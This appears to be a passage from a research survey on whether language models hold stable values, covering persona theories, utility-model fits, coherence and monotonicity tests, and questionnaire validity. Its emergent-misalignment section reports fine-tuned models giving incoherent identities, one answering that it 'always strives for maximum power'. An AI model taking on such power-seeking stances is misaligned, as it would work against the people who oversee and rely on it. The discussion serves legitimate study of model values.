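In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text that was not in its voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that proposed to flip a coin, with heads meaning a harmless probability problem and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it gave substantially higher probability to the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model mostly gave each result about 50%.

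This is evidence against the strictest version of the characters view, in which the network only predicts text and all values belong to the characters it simulates. It is not strong evidence for hidden goals, because the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and completed the file, much as a base model would. They expect that much longer post-training could make chatbots less like characters, but they had not noticed this during 2025, when developers considerably scaled up post-training.

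### Whether enough characters can fit anything

The formula can fit any result if the number of characters is unlimited, and no experiment on chatbots can remove this weakness. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 different sets of answers. If each set has its own character, some choice of weights will reproduce any pattern of answers, including one generated by tossing a coin ten times. Positing a new character for every prompt would also fit any pattern. An account that allows characters to be added freely therefore can't be refuted, and it doesn't explain why a model gives the answers it does.

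A small set of characters must predict answers that were not used to choose the characters. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions under 30 framings and records 3,000 yes rates. A two-character account needs 200 yes rates, one per character for each question, and 30 weights, one for each framing, so it must fit the 3,000 recorded rates with 230 numbers. The researcher then tries a new framing, estimates character A's weight from 20 of the questions, and predicts the other 80. If these predictions are no better than each question's average over the old framings, the two-character account is wrong. The researcher can add more characters, but each one has to improve the predictions for new framings, not just the fit to old data.

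The test assumes that a framing changes only the weights on the characters, but the same character may well behave differently in different settings, as a priest might with a dying woman and a pollster. *R²A* allows for this by letting a character's behaviour depend on the task. That is more realistic, but it adds free parameters and makes the account harder to refute. A habit of saying yes would also make answers shift together. A researcher can check for it by including each statement along with its negation. The habit would push both answers towards yes, while a change of character would push them in opposite directions.

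### Whether training selects coherent characters

If fine-tuning selects characters, researchers should be able to predict which character a set of examples will select. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, made such a prediction, and it failed. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to answer one question, "What's your favorite sports team?" The first copy was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal American states, and the second on 99 naming teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative.

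Both models then answered nine political questions on a scale from 0 to 9, such as how much they supported gay marriage and the immigration agency ICE. The original model had put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine. The fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, and their answers resembled each other on most questions. Neither showed a clear partisan direction. Both supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion.

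Terry then held some of the more extreme answers fixed and asked the models to explain them. After a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes corrected it to a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. A character who opposed gay marriage would have defended the rating. The fine-tuned models also struggled to justify ordinary answers that the original model nearly always justified.

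The failed prediction is weaker evidence against the persona selection model than it may seem. Fans of Southern teams hold all sorts of political views, so the examples revealed little about politics. The examples also contained about a hundred different answers to a question about one favourite, which no real fan would give. The training rewarded stating a preference outright, while the original model usually denied having opinions. Terry suggests that learning to express opinions at all may explain much of the result, or that the models had partly lost the ability to give consistent answers. Under either explanation, the models' politics changed without the models adopting any recognisable character.

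Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested several of the fine-tuned models used as evidence for emergent misalignment. They wrote 175 short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, chosen so that contradictory answers could not easily be explained by ambiguity or indifference. They asked a model each question 20 times, with the same wording and in separate conversations. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 group the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They used the group sizes to calculate an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 replies are compatible and 20 if no two are.

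The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When the researchers asked this version 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. When asked about unintended goals, the version trained on insecure code answered once that it always strives for maximum power, and another time that it wants to make the world a better place, no matter what it takes.

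The low scores of the standard models suggest that post-training leaves the Assistant's main commitments fairly settled, at least on questions with clear answers. But developers are also most likely to have trained their models on these questions, and Graham and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee that a model is coherent. Some of the contradiction in the fine-tuned models may be due to damage to their abilities. The insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by 16 percentage points. But other fine-tuned models did no worse on that test after fine-tuning and still contradicted themselves more than the standard models did.

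An advocate of the characters view can accept most of this. Marks and colleagues say that insecure code is evidence for several kinds of speaker, including malicious, subversive and sarcastic ones, so different samples could well come from different speakers. A model trained on harmless-looking facts from Hitler's biography is harder to explain this way. It often answered as Hitler when asked who it was, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who *they* were. No character who believed he was Hitler would say this. Graham and colleagues conclude that the model brings up Nazi themes in any context and does not have a coherent Hitler persona. When they mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two other models, trained on politically slanted economics, the contradictions fell back to the normal level. That suggests the problem comes from narrow training and may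 not occur in ordinary post-training, which uses much more varied data.

They also tested framing by asking 20 questions, nearly all factual, in a neutral form and with two irrelevant additions, such as the offer of a tip or a threat. Every standard model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20. The researchers divided the spread in each model's answers into variation between framings and variation within each framing. Where answers varied a lot, as in the fine-tuned models, the variation within framings was several times larger than the variation between them.

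The framings may still have had a large effect. In the earlier example, one framing produced 74% yes and the other 34%. By the same measure, the total spread there is 0.69 nats (a unit of entropy), with 0.61 within the framings and only 0.08 between them. A mixture can therefore shift by 40 percentage points between framings while most of its measured spread still looks like noise.

Neither study asked a model several value questions in one conversation. If the insecure-code model claimed in its first reply to want power, nobody knows whether its later replies would fit that claim. If they did, its contradictions between conversations would look like different characters speaking. Otherwise, there would be little reason to describe it as simulating characters.

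## The view that values exist but prompts bring them out poorly

Contradictory answers could come from a model with one settled preference that it reports badly, rather than from different characters. The elicitation view distinguishes what a model is disposed to favour from what a particular prompt makes it say, and holds that the contradictions arise in the step from disposition to answer. Suppose a model slightly prefers a carbon tax to a tariff. If it has to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, a habit of picking option A may outweigh that preference. If a user asks for its opinion instead, post-training may have taught it to reply that it has none.

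On the elicitation view the question may be perfectly good, whereas on the measurement view the question is at fault. If the elicitation view is right and the errors vary haphazardly from prompt to prompt, they should largely cancel when a researcher combines many answers. The combined answers should then predict the model's choices in untested cases. If the answers did not reflect underlying values, combining them would not help.

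### Fitting a utility model

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this prediction on 23 models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 1, ten times in each order.

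They then fitted a utility model of a type named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one asking to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y. If both variances are 1, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1/√2), which is 76%. If both variances are 0.25, the probability is Φ(1/√0.5), or 92%. The average preference is the same in both cases, but the model's choices are more consistent in the second.

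The formula fits the elicitation view, with μ representing what the model favours and σ representing how unreliably it answers. But σ can account only for random variation. A prompt that makes a model more cautious may lower its rating of every risky outcome at once, which changes the μ values and gives the researcher a different ranking. The average of two such rankings may describe neither, as with GLM-4.7's three answers.

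Mazeika and colleagues sampled 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes, concentrating on pairs that looked close or contained outcomes they had rarely tested. They used these pairs to fit a utility model with 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The utility model predicted GPT-4o's preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs they had held back, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random. Accuracy rose with the language models' general capability. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas coin tosses would produce such cycles in 25%.

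These results count heavily against the claim that a model's choices are arbitrary. GPT-4o's choices, whatever produces them, fit a ranking of hundreds of outcomes that also predicts its choices on new pairs. However, many of the pairs are easy, since any system that has learned ordinary opinion will rank a kayak above a devastating asteroid. The larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. People learn many of their values from those around them too, so a conventional ranking can still reflect values. But good predictions across 500 assorted outcomes are weak evidence that a model's values are stable on contested subjects such as euthanasia, where Moore and colleagues found the least consistency.

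### Whether the ranking survives a change of prompt

To check whether the fitted utilities depended on the prompt, the researchers refitted them after five kinds of change. They translated the material into six other languages, altered capitalisation and spelling, reworded the question, relabelled the options, and placed the question after a long software-engineering task. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated throughout.

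A high correlation can hide many reversals. If utilities roughly follow a bell curve and two versions correlate at 0.95, both versions would order about 90% of pairs the same way (1/2 + arcsin(0.95)/π). The other 10% would reverse, mostly among the close choices where framing instability matters most. The researchers also used a weak baseline, comparing the correlations with those of random numbers. They published these checks for only two models, both from OpenAI.

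Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the elicitation view. Khan and colleagues collected survey answers from models including GPT-4o, and those answers often changed with the format. The two groups asked different questions, so their results are not directly comparable, but together the results suggest that a ranking fitted to thousands of choices can be stable even when single answers are not.

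Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that answers can also vary because each outcome is a piece of news, and how good the news is depends on what the model already assumes about the world. A model that assumes doctors can already cure cancer would give little value to the news that they can. A new wording could therefore change an answer by changing the model's assumptions, without changing its preference.

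### Order effects in close choices

Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that the order of the options matters because models have learned to express indifference by picking a fixed letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice depended on the content, not the letter. In pairs without a clear preference, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Averaging over both orders turns such pairs into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit much better across many models.

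The evidence supports a weaker claim, that order effects don't override strong preferences. If an answer depends on a leaning plus a push from the format, as in the earlier log-odds example, the push will decide only the close choices. A bias towards "A" would therefore produce the same pattern, even if the model wasn't using the letter to express anything. The weaker claim is still enough for the elicitation view.

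Averaging a model's replies over both orders of the options can make a slight preference look like almost perfect indifference. Suppose a model leans towards an option by 0.5 in log-odds, and the order adds or subtracts 3. The model picks that option 97% of the time in one order and 8% in the other, for an average of 52%. Without the order bias, it would pick it 62% of the time. Averaging the log-odds would recover the 0.5, but ten replies per order are too few to estimate log-odds when nearly all of them agree.

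### Whether a utility function is cheap to fit

A good fit may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who argued in 2014 that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. This works even when the choices form a cycle, if one describes the outcomes finely enough. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No ranking of the three drinks fits these choices. But if one treats "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was juice" as different outcomes and gives each its own number, the utility function fits perfectly but predicts nothing.

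Mazeika and colleagues did not have this freedom, because each outcome had to keep the same mean and variance in every pair. They also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its possible results. A good fit to ordinary pairs does not guarantee that these two values match, but the difference between them was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was close to an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

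The remaining objection concerns new outcomes, because the held-back pairs were new combinations of outcomes that already had a fitted number. Ajayi and colleagues argue that real values should also extend to outcomes outside the original set, and they designed an experiment to test this.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

They start with a principle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. If a model prefers A to B, then except in unusual cases it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 146 outcomes from the original set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property, such as the depth of a recession. They call each set of seven outcomes a ladder, and kept 100 ladders after an audit.

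They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, at temperature zero. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A model's strict monotonicity is the share of its curves in which the win rate never falls from one version to the next better one.

Across 16 model configurations, some with reasoning on and some with it off, strict monotonicity averaged 59.5%, ranging from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. So they could tell which version was better, but the improvement often made no difference when they compared the versions with something else.

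The results also conflict with the claim that coherence grows with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

A second test produced a more favourable result. The researchers fitted a regression to 80% of the combinations of version and statement, then used it to predict the model's choices in the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the regression gives a higher score to a trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome than to one in which it did not. The average AUC was 91.8%. When they shuffled the labels that marked how good each version was, the average fell to 66.4%. It stayed above 50% because some of the 30 statements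 are easier to beat than others. So a model's choices depend on how good the version is, even though many of the curves dip somewhere. An advocate of the elicitation view would expect roughly this pattern from a real preference that prompts bring out unreliably, but Ajayi and colleagues think it falls short of coherent values.

### What counts as a failure

How much the 59.5% matters depends on what makes a curve fail. Ajayi and colleagues describe the failure as a cycle, in which a model prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, but strict monotonicity fails many curves that contain no cycle. If improving A lowers its win rate against B from 0.95 to 0.90, the curve fails even though the model still prefers both versions of A to B. In the paper's example, a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 is enough.

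Each curve has six steps, and a dip in the win rate at any of them fails the whole curve. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the win rate held or rose at about 92% of them, which sounds much less damning. But the researchers report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so some of the dips may be complete reversals. The paper defines a count of statistically significant dips, which would help settle this, but leaves it out of the main tables.

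The measure is also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. Consider a model that answers "A" to everything. Since each outcome appears as option A half the time, every version wins exactly 10 of its 20 trials, and the model scores 100% without responding to the content at all. (Direct comparisons within a ladder would expose it, because it would get only half of them right.)

Opus 4.6 has the highest strict monotonicity, but its curves are notably flat. With reasoning, only 58.0% of them show a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. By contrast, 86.1% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves without reasoning show a reliable trend, but only 25.3% pass the strict monotonicity test. A flat curve can be sensible. For example, no improvement to a car should make it preferable to a child's life. But a flat curve gives no evidence that the model's preferences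 extend to new outcomes.

The ladders are another weak point. Opus 4.6 wrote them, human reviewers flagged 35 for revision, and GPT-5.5 did the final audit. Part of the audit checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders passed this check, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders lack a clear pass. If a better version of a policy also sounds more expensive, a dip may be a reasonable response to the expense.

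The dips vary by subject, which Ajayi and colleagues give as one reason to think they are more than noise. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged about 40% on religion and on personal freedom, and 68% on outcomes about life and species. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would fit the instability Moore and colleagues found on contested topics. But the experiment had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few badly written ladders could also explain the difference.

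### Whether reasoning reveals a preference or constructs one

If models report their preferences badly because they answer too quickly, letting them reason first should help. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning first. The table gives percentages of curves.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Reliable upward trend, no reasoning | Reliable upward trend, with reasoning |
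|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models, by a lot in the GPT-5.4 family and by a few points in Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, but lowered it by almost nine points in GLM-4.5. The share of curves with a reliable upward trend fell in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves, which pass the monotonicity test more easily.

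The predictive test supports the same conclusion. Reasoning raised the AUC of GPT-5.4 Nano by 8.9 points, but it also raised the score with shuffled labels, so the margin between the two grew by only 2.5 points. The margin grew by 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and shrank slightly for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning makes existing preferences accessible rather than creating new ones. They argue that if reasoning constructed coherence, it should help most on the subjects where models were least coherent, but it helped least on those. But within the GPT-5.4 family, Nano was the least coherent model without reasoning and gained the most from it, 32.9 points against 17.3 for the full GPT-5.4. By the same argument, reasoning would be constructing preferences in Nano.

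A better test would compare the model's choices with and without reasoning. Strict monotonicity shows only whether each set of choices is orderly, so a model could score well both times even if it ranked outcomes one way without reasoning and the opposite way with it. If reasoning reveals an existing preference, utilities fitted to many quick answers should predict the reasoned ones, and separate runs of reasoning should reach the same conclusion. If reasoning constructs the preference, the runs will disagree, though each may be orderly. In the hiring experiment by Khan and colleagues, asking for reasoning first changed ratings a lot on one cultural contrast and hardly at all on another. So quick and reasoned answers may agree closely on some subjects, while on others a researcher has to decide which to believe.

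A constructed preference could still be a value in this report's sense. Someone who hears about a proposed law for the first time has no stored opinion of it, but she may reach the same verdict whenever she thinks it through, because she starts from the same commitments. Her tendency to reach that verdict is a lasting disposition, unless the verdict depends on how the proposal is worded.

### Trained caution

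Caution is harder to correct for than haste, because it is unclear whether the cautious answer or the forced one shows the model's preference. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people over another's when a user asks outright, while its forced choices imply that it values their lives differently. They treat the choices as evidence of its real values. But GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time Khan and colleagues offered that option, so equality could equally be its settled preference, which the forced choice distorts.

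A utility model cannot show which of these accounts is correct, because it is fitted to whatever answers the researcher supplies. Advocates of the elicitation view therefore need a way to identify good prompts that does not depend on which answers the researcher expected. Without one, they can dismiss any answer that does not fit their view as poor elicitation, much as advocates of the characters view can attribute it to another character.

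Researchers can make progress by giving a model a known preference and finding which prompts recover it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* did this with two levels of risk aversion. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new comparisons from 73.2% to 90.6%. But they used the same forced-choice format in training and testing, so the model may have learned only how to answer that kind of question. A stronger test would be to train the preference in one format and look for it in others.

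### A steady core around which answers vary

The largest study to support the elicitation view is *Do LLMs Have Values?*, from September 2026. It calls the variation in a model's answers "swing" and the tendency to return to the same stance "rigidity". It attributes each answer to the prompt, any reasoning before the answer, and the dispositions in the model's weights. On this account, a model can have a stable core of values and still show swing, because the prompt and the reasoning move its answers around that core.

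They first demonstrated both properties on the emoji task. A model counted as rigid if it repeated its favourite emoji more often than that emoji was correct. Consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. Repeating the same wrong guess is stable behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model ranks any outcome above another.

In the main experiment, which is more relevant, the researchers gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries using 625 scenarios. They scored the answers on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as power, tradition and benevolence, and placed about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in the same ten-dimensional space. Because a model's answers vary, they represented each model as a cloud of points and measured the distances between clouds. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were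 from each other. Differences in the average answer accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance, and differences in spread accounted for the rest. The models also clustered together. The researchers conclude that training has given the models a narrow core of values that no human population shares.

Shared answering habits could produce the same cluster. If most models avoid the bottom of a rating scale, or tend to call everything fairly important, they will all end up in the same region, far from most people. Asking 150,000 questions does not remove such a habit, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. Such habits may affect the human data too. The researchers sort people into five types, and one type, about a quarter of the respondents, has subdued scores on all ten values. Someone who rated everything low would fit this type, whatever their priorities.

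One way to separate values from rating habits is to subtract each respondent's average rating across the ten values from its rating of each value. The differences show which values a respondent rates above the others, regardless of how high its ratings are overall. If models still clustered after this correction and also answered reversed statements consistently, rating habits would be a much less plausible explanation.

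The researchers take the low variation in many models' answers as further evidence of a stable core. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the population of any country. But this compares one system answering repeatedly with a population of different people, and one person who took the survey repeatedly would presumably vary far less than her whole country. The other ten models are therefore more surprising, since their answers varied at least as much as those of the most uniform country. Some of the 625 scenarios may have given them good reasons to answer differently. Where the scenarios gave no such reasons, a single prompt would reveal very little about what such a model favours, even if it has a stable core.

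## The view that instruments built for humans measure models badly

The measurement view holds that a model's answers shift because the instruments were made for people, and that a better instrument should remove the shifts, whereas the elicitation view holds that single answers may shift under any instrument. A bad instrument can also make a model look steadier than it is.

### What a value questionnaire assumes

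Anyone who scores a value questionnaire assumes that respondents read the items and use the answer scale as people generally do. One item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone who finds it important to care for the people close to them, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble this person. Most people will think of their family and friends. A chatbot has neither, so it may instead rate whether caring for one's family is good, or answer as a kind assistant ought to. An answer of 5 may also reflect a habit of giving high numbers.

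The scoring also assumes that the respondent's values are organised as they are in people. The questionnaire is based on Schwartz's theory, which originally had ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive, so people who prize independence tend to welcome novelty too. Values on opposite sides conflict, so people who care a lot about power tend to care less about universalism. A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 values.

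A chatbot's dispositions might be organised differently from a person's. It could have lasting tendencies to withhold dangerous information and to defer to the user, neither of which is a value on Schwartz's circle. The questionnaire would still score it on each of his values.

### A score that is reliable but not valid

Psychologists often estimate a questionnaire's reliability from how strongly the answers to its items correlate, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But the questionnaire is valid only if the trait it is meant to measure causes those correlations.

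In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 post-trained models 29 instruments that measure personality or attitudes to risk. They used reversed items to separate a model's traits from its habits of answering. In a scale for neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both kinds of item. The first kind gives a neuroticism score of 4, and the second, once reversed, gives 2. The average is 3, the midpoint, so the model shows no leaning on neuroticism, only a habit of answering one point above the middle. If the questionnaire had contained only items of the first kind, the model would have looked neurotic. If other models had the same habit to different degrees, their answers to those items would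 also have been correlated, producing a high Cronbach's alpha.

Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on the instruments with few or no reversed items. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero and alpha turned negative. Five of the 56 models gave the same number for all 300 items of a personality inventory. On that inventory, response habits accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models had weaker response habits than the open ones, but even the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 changed noticeably depending on which items the researchers scored.

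These figures describe differences between models, so they could miss a trait that all the models share. If post-training had made every model equally calm, calmness could not explain why their scores differ. But most of the trait estimates were close to the midpoint, which suggests the models did not share a strong trait. Meyer and colleagues did not test values, and they say their results may not extend beyond personality and risk.

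The results only partly support the measurement view. Balancing the items improved the instrument and removed a false profile, but no clear profile replaced it. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the instruments or the models are at fault. Many of the items, such as one about liking parties, assume a kind of life that a model doesn't have.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

To compare a model's score with a person's, a researcher needs measurement invariance, which means that the same score means the same thing in both groups. Formally:

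P(answer | trait, group) = P(answer | trait)

A questionnaire is invariant if, among respondents with the same level of a trait, knowing which group someone belongs to does not help predict their answers. Suppose a person and a model are equally extraverted, but the model tends to agree with whatever it reads. The model will score higher than the person on items about enjoying company, so the questionnaire is not invariant.

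Researchers cannot observe a personality trait directly, so they check whether questionnaire items relate to one another in the same way in models as in humans. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answer a personality questionnaire as 100 different characters. In human data, the items fall into five groups, one for each of the "Big Five" traits, but none of the models reproduced this pattern cleanly. GPT-4's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items on a scale are answered, was still at least 0.90.

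On another questionnaire, the models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. On a scale of this tendency from 0 (no bias) to 4 (strong agreement with everything), GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of about a million people, and the other two models scored about 1.5.

A questionnaire can fail a strict test of invariance and still be useful, because some that psychologists use on people fail too. *GYROval* cites Sokolov's finding that a well-known index of emancipative values is not invariant across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, argues that researchers make too much of non-invariance. The human data collected with the personality questionnaire also fell short of the usual standards under the simplest statistical model, and GPT-4's data fitted about as well. A more detailed model, which allowed for a tendency to agree, brought the human data up to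 or close to those standards, but the researchers could not get it to produce a solution for any of the language models. Those language models are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence that researchers need to check invariance than that current models lack it.

### Whether models reproduce the human value circle

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar check to values. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with three items for each of the 19 values. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times for each of five prompts, answering all the items in one conversation each time.

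For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the scores for each pair of values were correlated across the 300 runs. They then drew a map with strongly correlated values close together, laid it over a map based on 53,472 people, and added up the squared distances between matching points. A perfect match would give zero. With the standard instructions, the total was between 0.42 and 0.92, depending on the model and temperature. When the prompt also told the model to answer as a person who held one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, the total fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. Giving the model a name, a short biography or demographic details mostly produced totals in between.

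The instruction named only one value, but most of the models also gave high ratings to its neighbours on the circle and low ratings to the values opposite it. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot be treated as an individual with coherent priorities, but that a suitable prompt can make it produce a population of individuals who each have them.

The poor match under the standard instructions is weaker evidence than it seems. Schwartz's circle describes how values vary together across people, whereas these 300 runs came from one model and differed only through sampling and whether the questionnaire used male or female wording. If one person filled in the form 300 times, the small variations in her answers probably wouldn't fit the circle either. A more serious problem is that the models sometimes gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value within one run.

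The good match shows that models can work out what else a person with a given value is likely to care about. They could have learned this from ordinary text or from the questionnaire itself, since *GYROval* cites evidence that the questionnaire appears in training data. Either way, the result fits the characters view at least as well as the measurement view. A human questionnaire works reasonably well when the model plays a human character, but that doesn't show it works for the Assistant.

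### Correcting for option order and scoring

*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposes that a personality test is reliable only if the answers do not depend on the order of the options. Researchers can correct for order by asking each question with the options in many orders and averaging the results, which is easier than correcting a mismatch between human and model values.

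In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey, on topics such as sex, income and health insurance, and recorded the probability of each option letter. The models showed a strong bias related to the letter A. After correcting for this bias, base models gave nearly equal probabilities to all the options, whatever the question. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

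A model that spreads its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided, which offers a simpler explanation for reports that models represent some groups better than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in surveys of political and social opinion. Earlier researchers had reported that base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics, the income and political groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

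The census answers reveal little about values. A model has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread is arguably the best answer it can give. Averaging probabilities can also hide a slight leaning when order bias is strong, as in the earlier log-odds example. Still, correcting for order bias revealed no clear answers in base models, as the no-values view would predict.

The scoring method can also create instability. It is convenient to read the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters, but Wang and colleagues (cited by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) found that in post-trained models these do not match the answers the models write out. Sühr and colleagues recorded every unusable reply as a 3, the midpoint of the scale, so a new wording that makes a model refuse more often will move its score towards the middle, as if its opinions had become more moderate.

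Better scoring may therefore remove some, but probably not all, of the apparent instability. *GYROval* describes a comparison by Shen and colleagues, who gave the World Values Survey to ten models and tried several scoring methods. Scoring by the probability of the whole answer text was the most robust, but the models favoured particular options and gave unstable answers under every method.

### A benchmark written for models

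*GYROval*, published in September 2026, replaces questionnaire items with short scenarios written for language models, in which the model chooses between two defensible courses of action. The benchmark measures two dimensions of culture from Inglehart and Welzel, one from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to emancipation. It has one scenario for each of the 224 combinations of seven themes (such as family and work), four roles and eight aspects of the two dimensions. Depending on the role, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges what somebody else did. The model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side.

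Twenty models answered in English at temperature zero, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at the temperature their developers recommend. Scores depended heavily on the model's role, with models choosing the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but only 57% of the time when acting as an agent.

The benchmark's main claim is that the models keep roughly the same ranking even when their scores shift. The table shows the average rank correlation between conditions. The maximum is the estimated correlation for perfectly stable models. It is lower for roles because each role has its own scenarios.

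| What changed | Emancipative values (maximum) | Secular values (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| Language | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |

Changing the temperature or language made little difference to the ranking, but changing the role made more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both dimensions, while T-lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on emancipative values. The scenarios differed between roles, which may explain some of the effect of role on scores. But every model faced the same scenarios, and Mistral Medium 3.1's emancipative score varied by only 7 percentage points between roles, compared with 46 for the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max. A change of role can also be a good reason to choose differently, since acting on someone's behalf calls for more caution than commenting on what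 they did.

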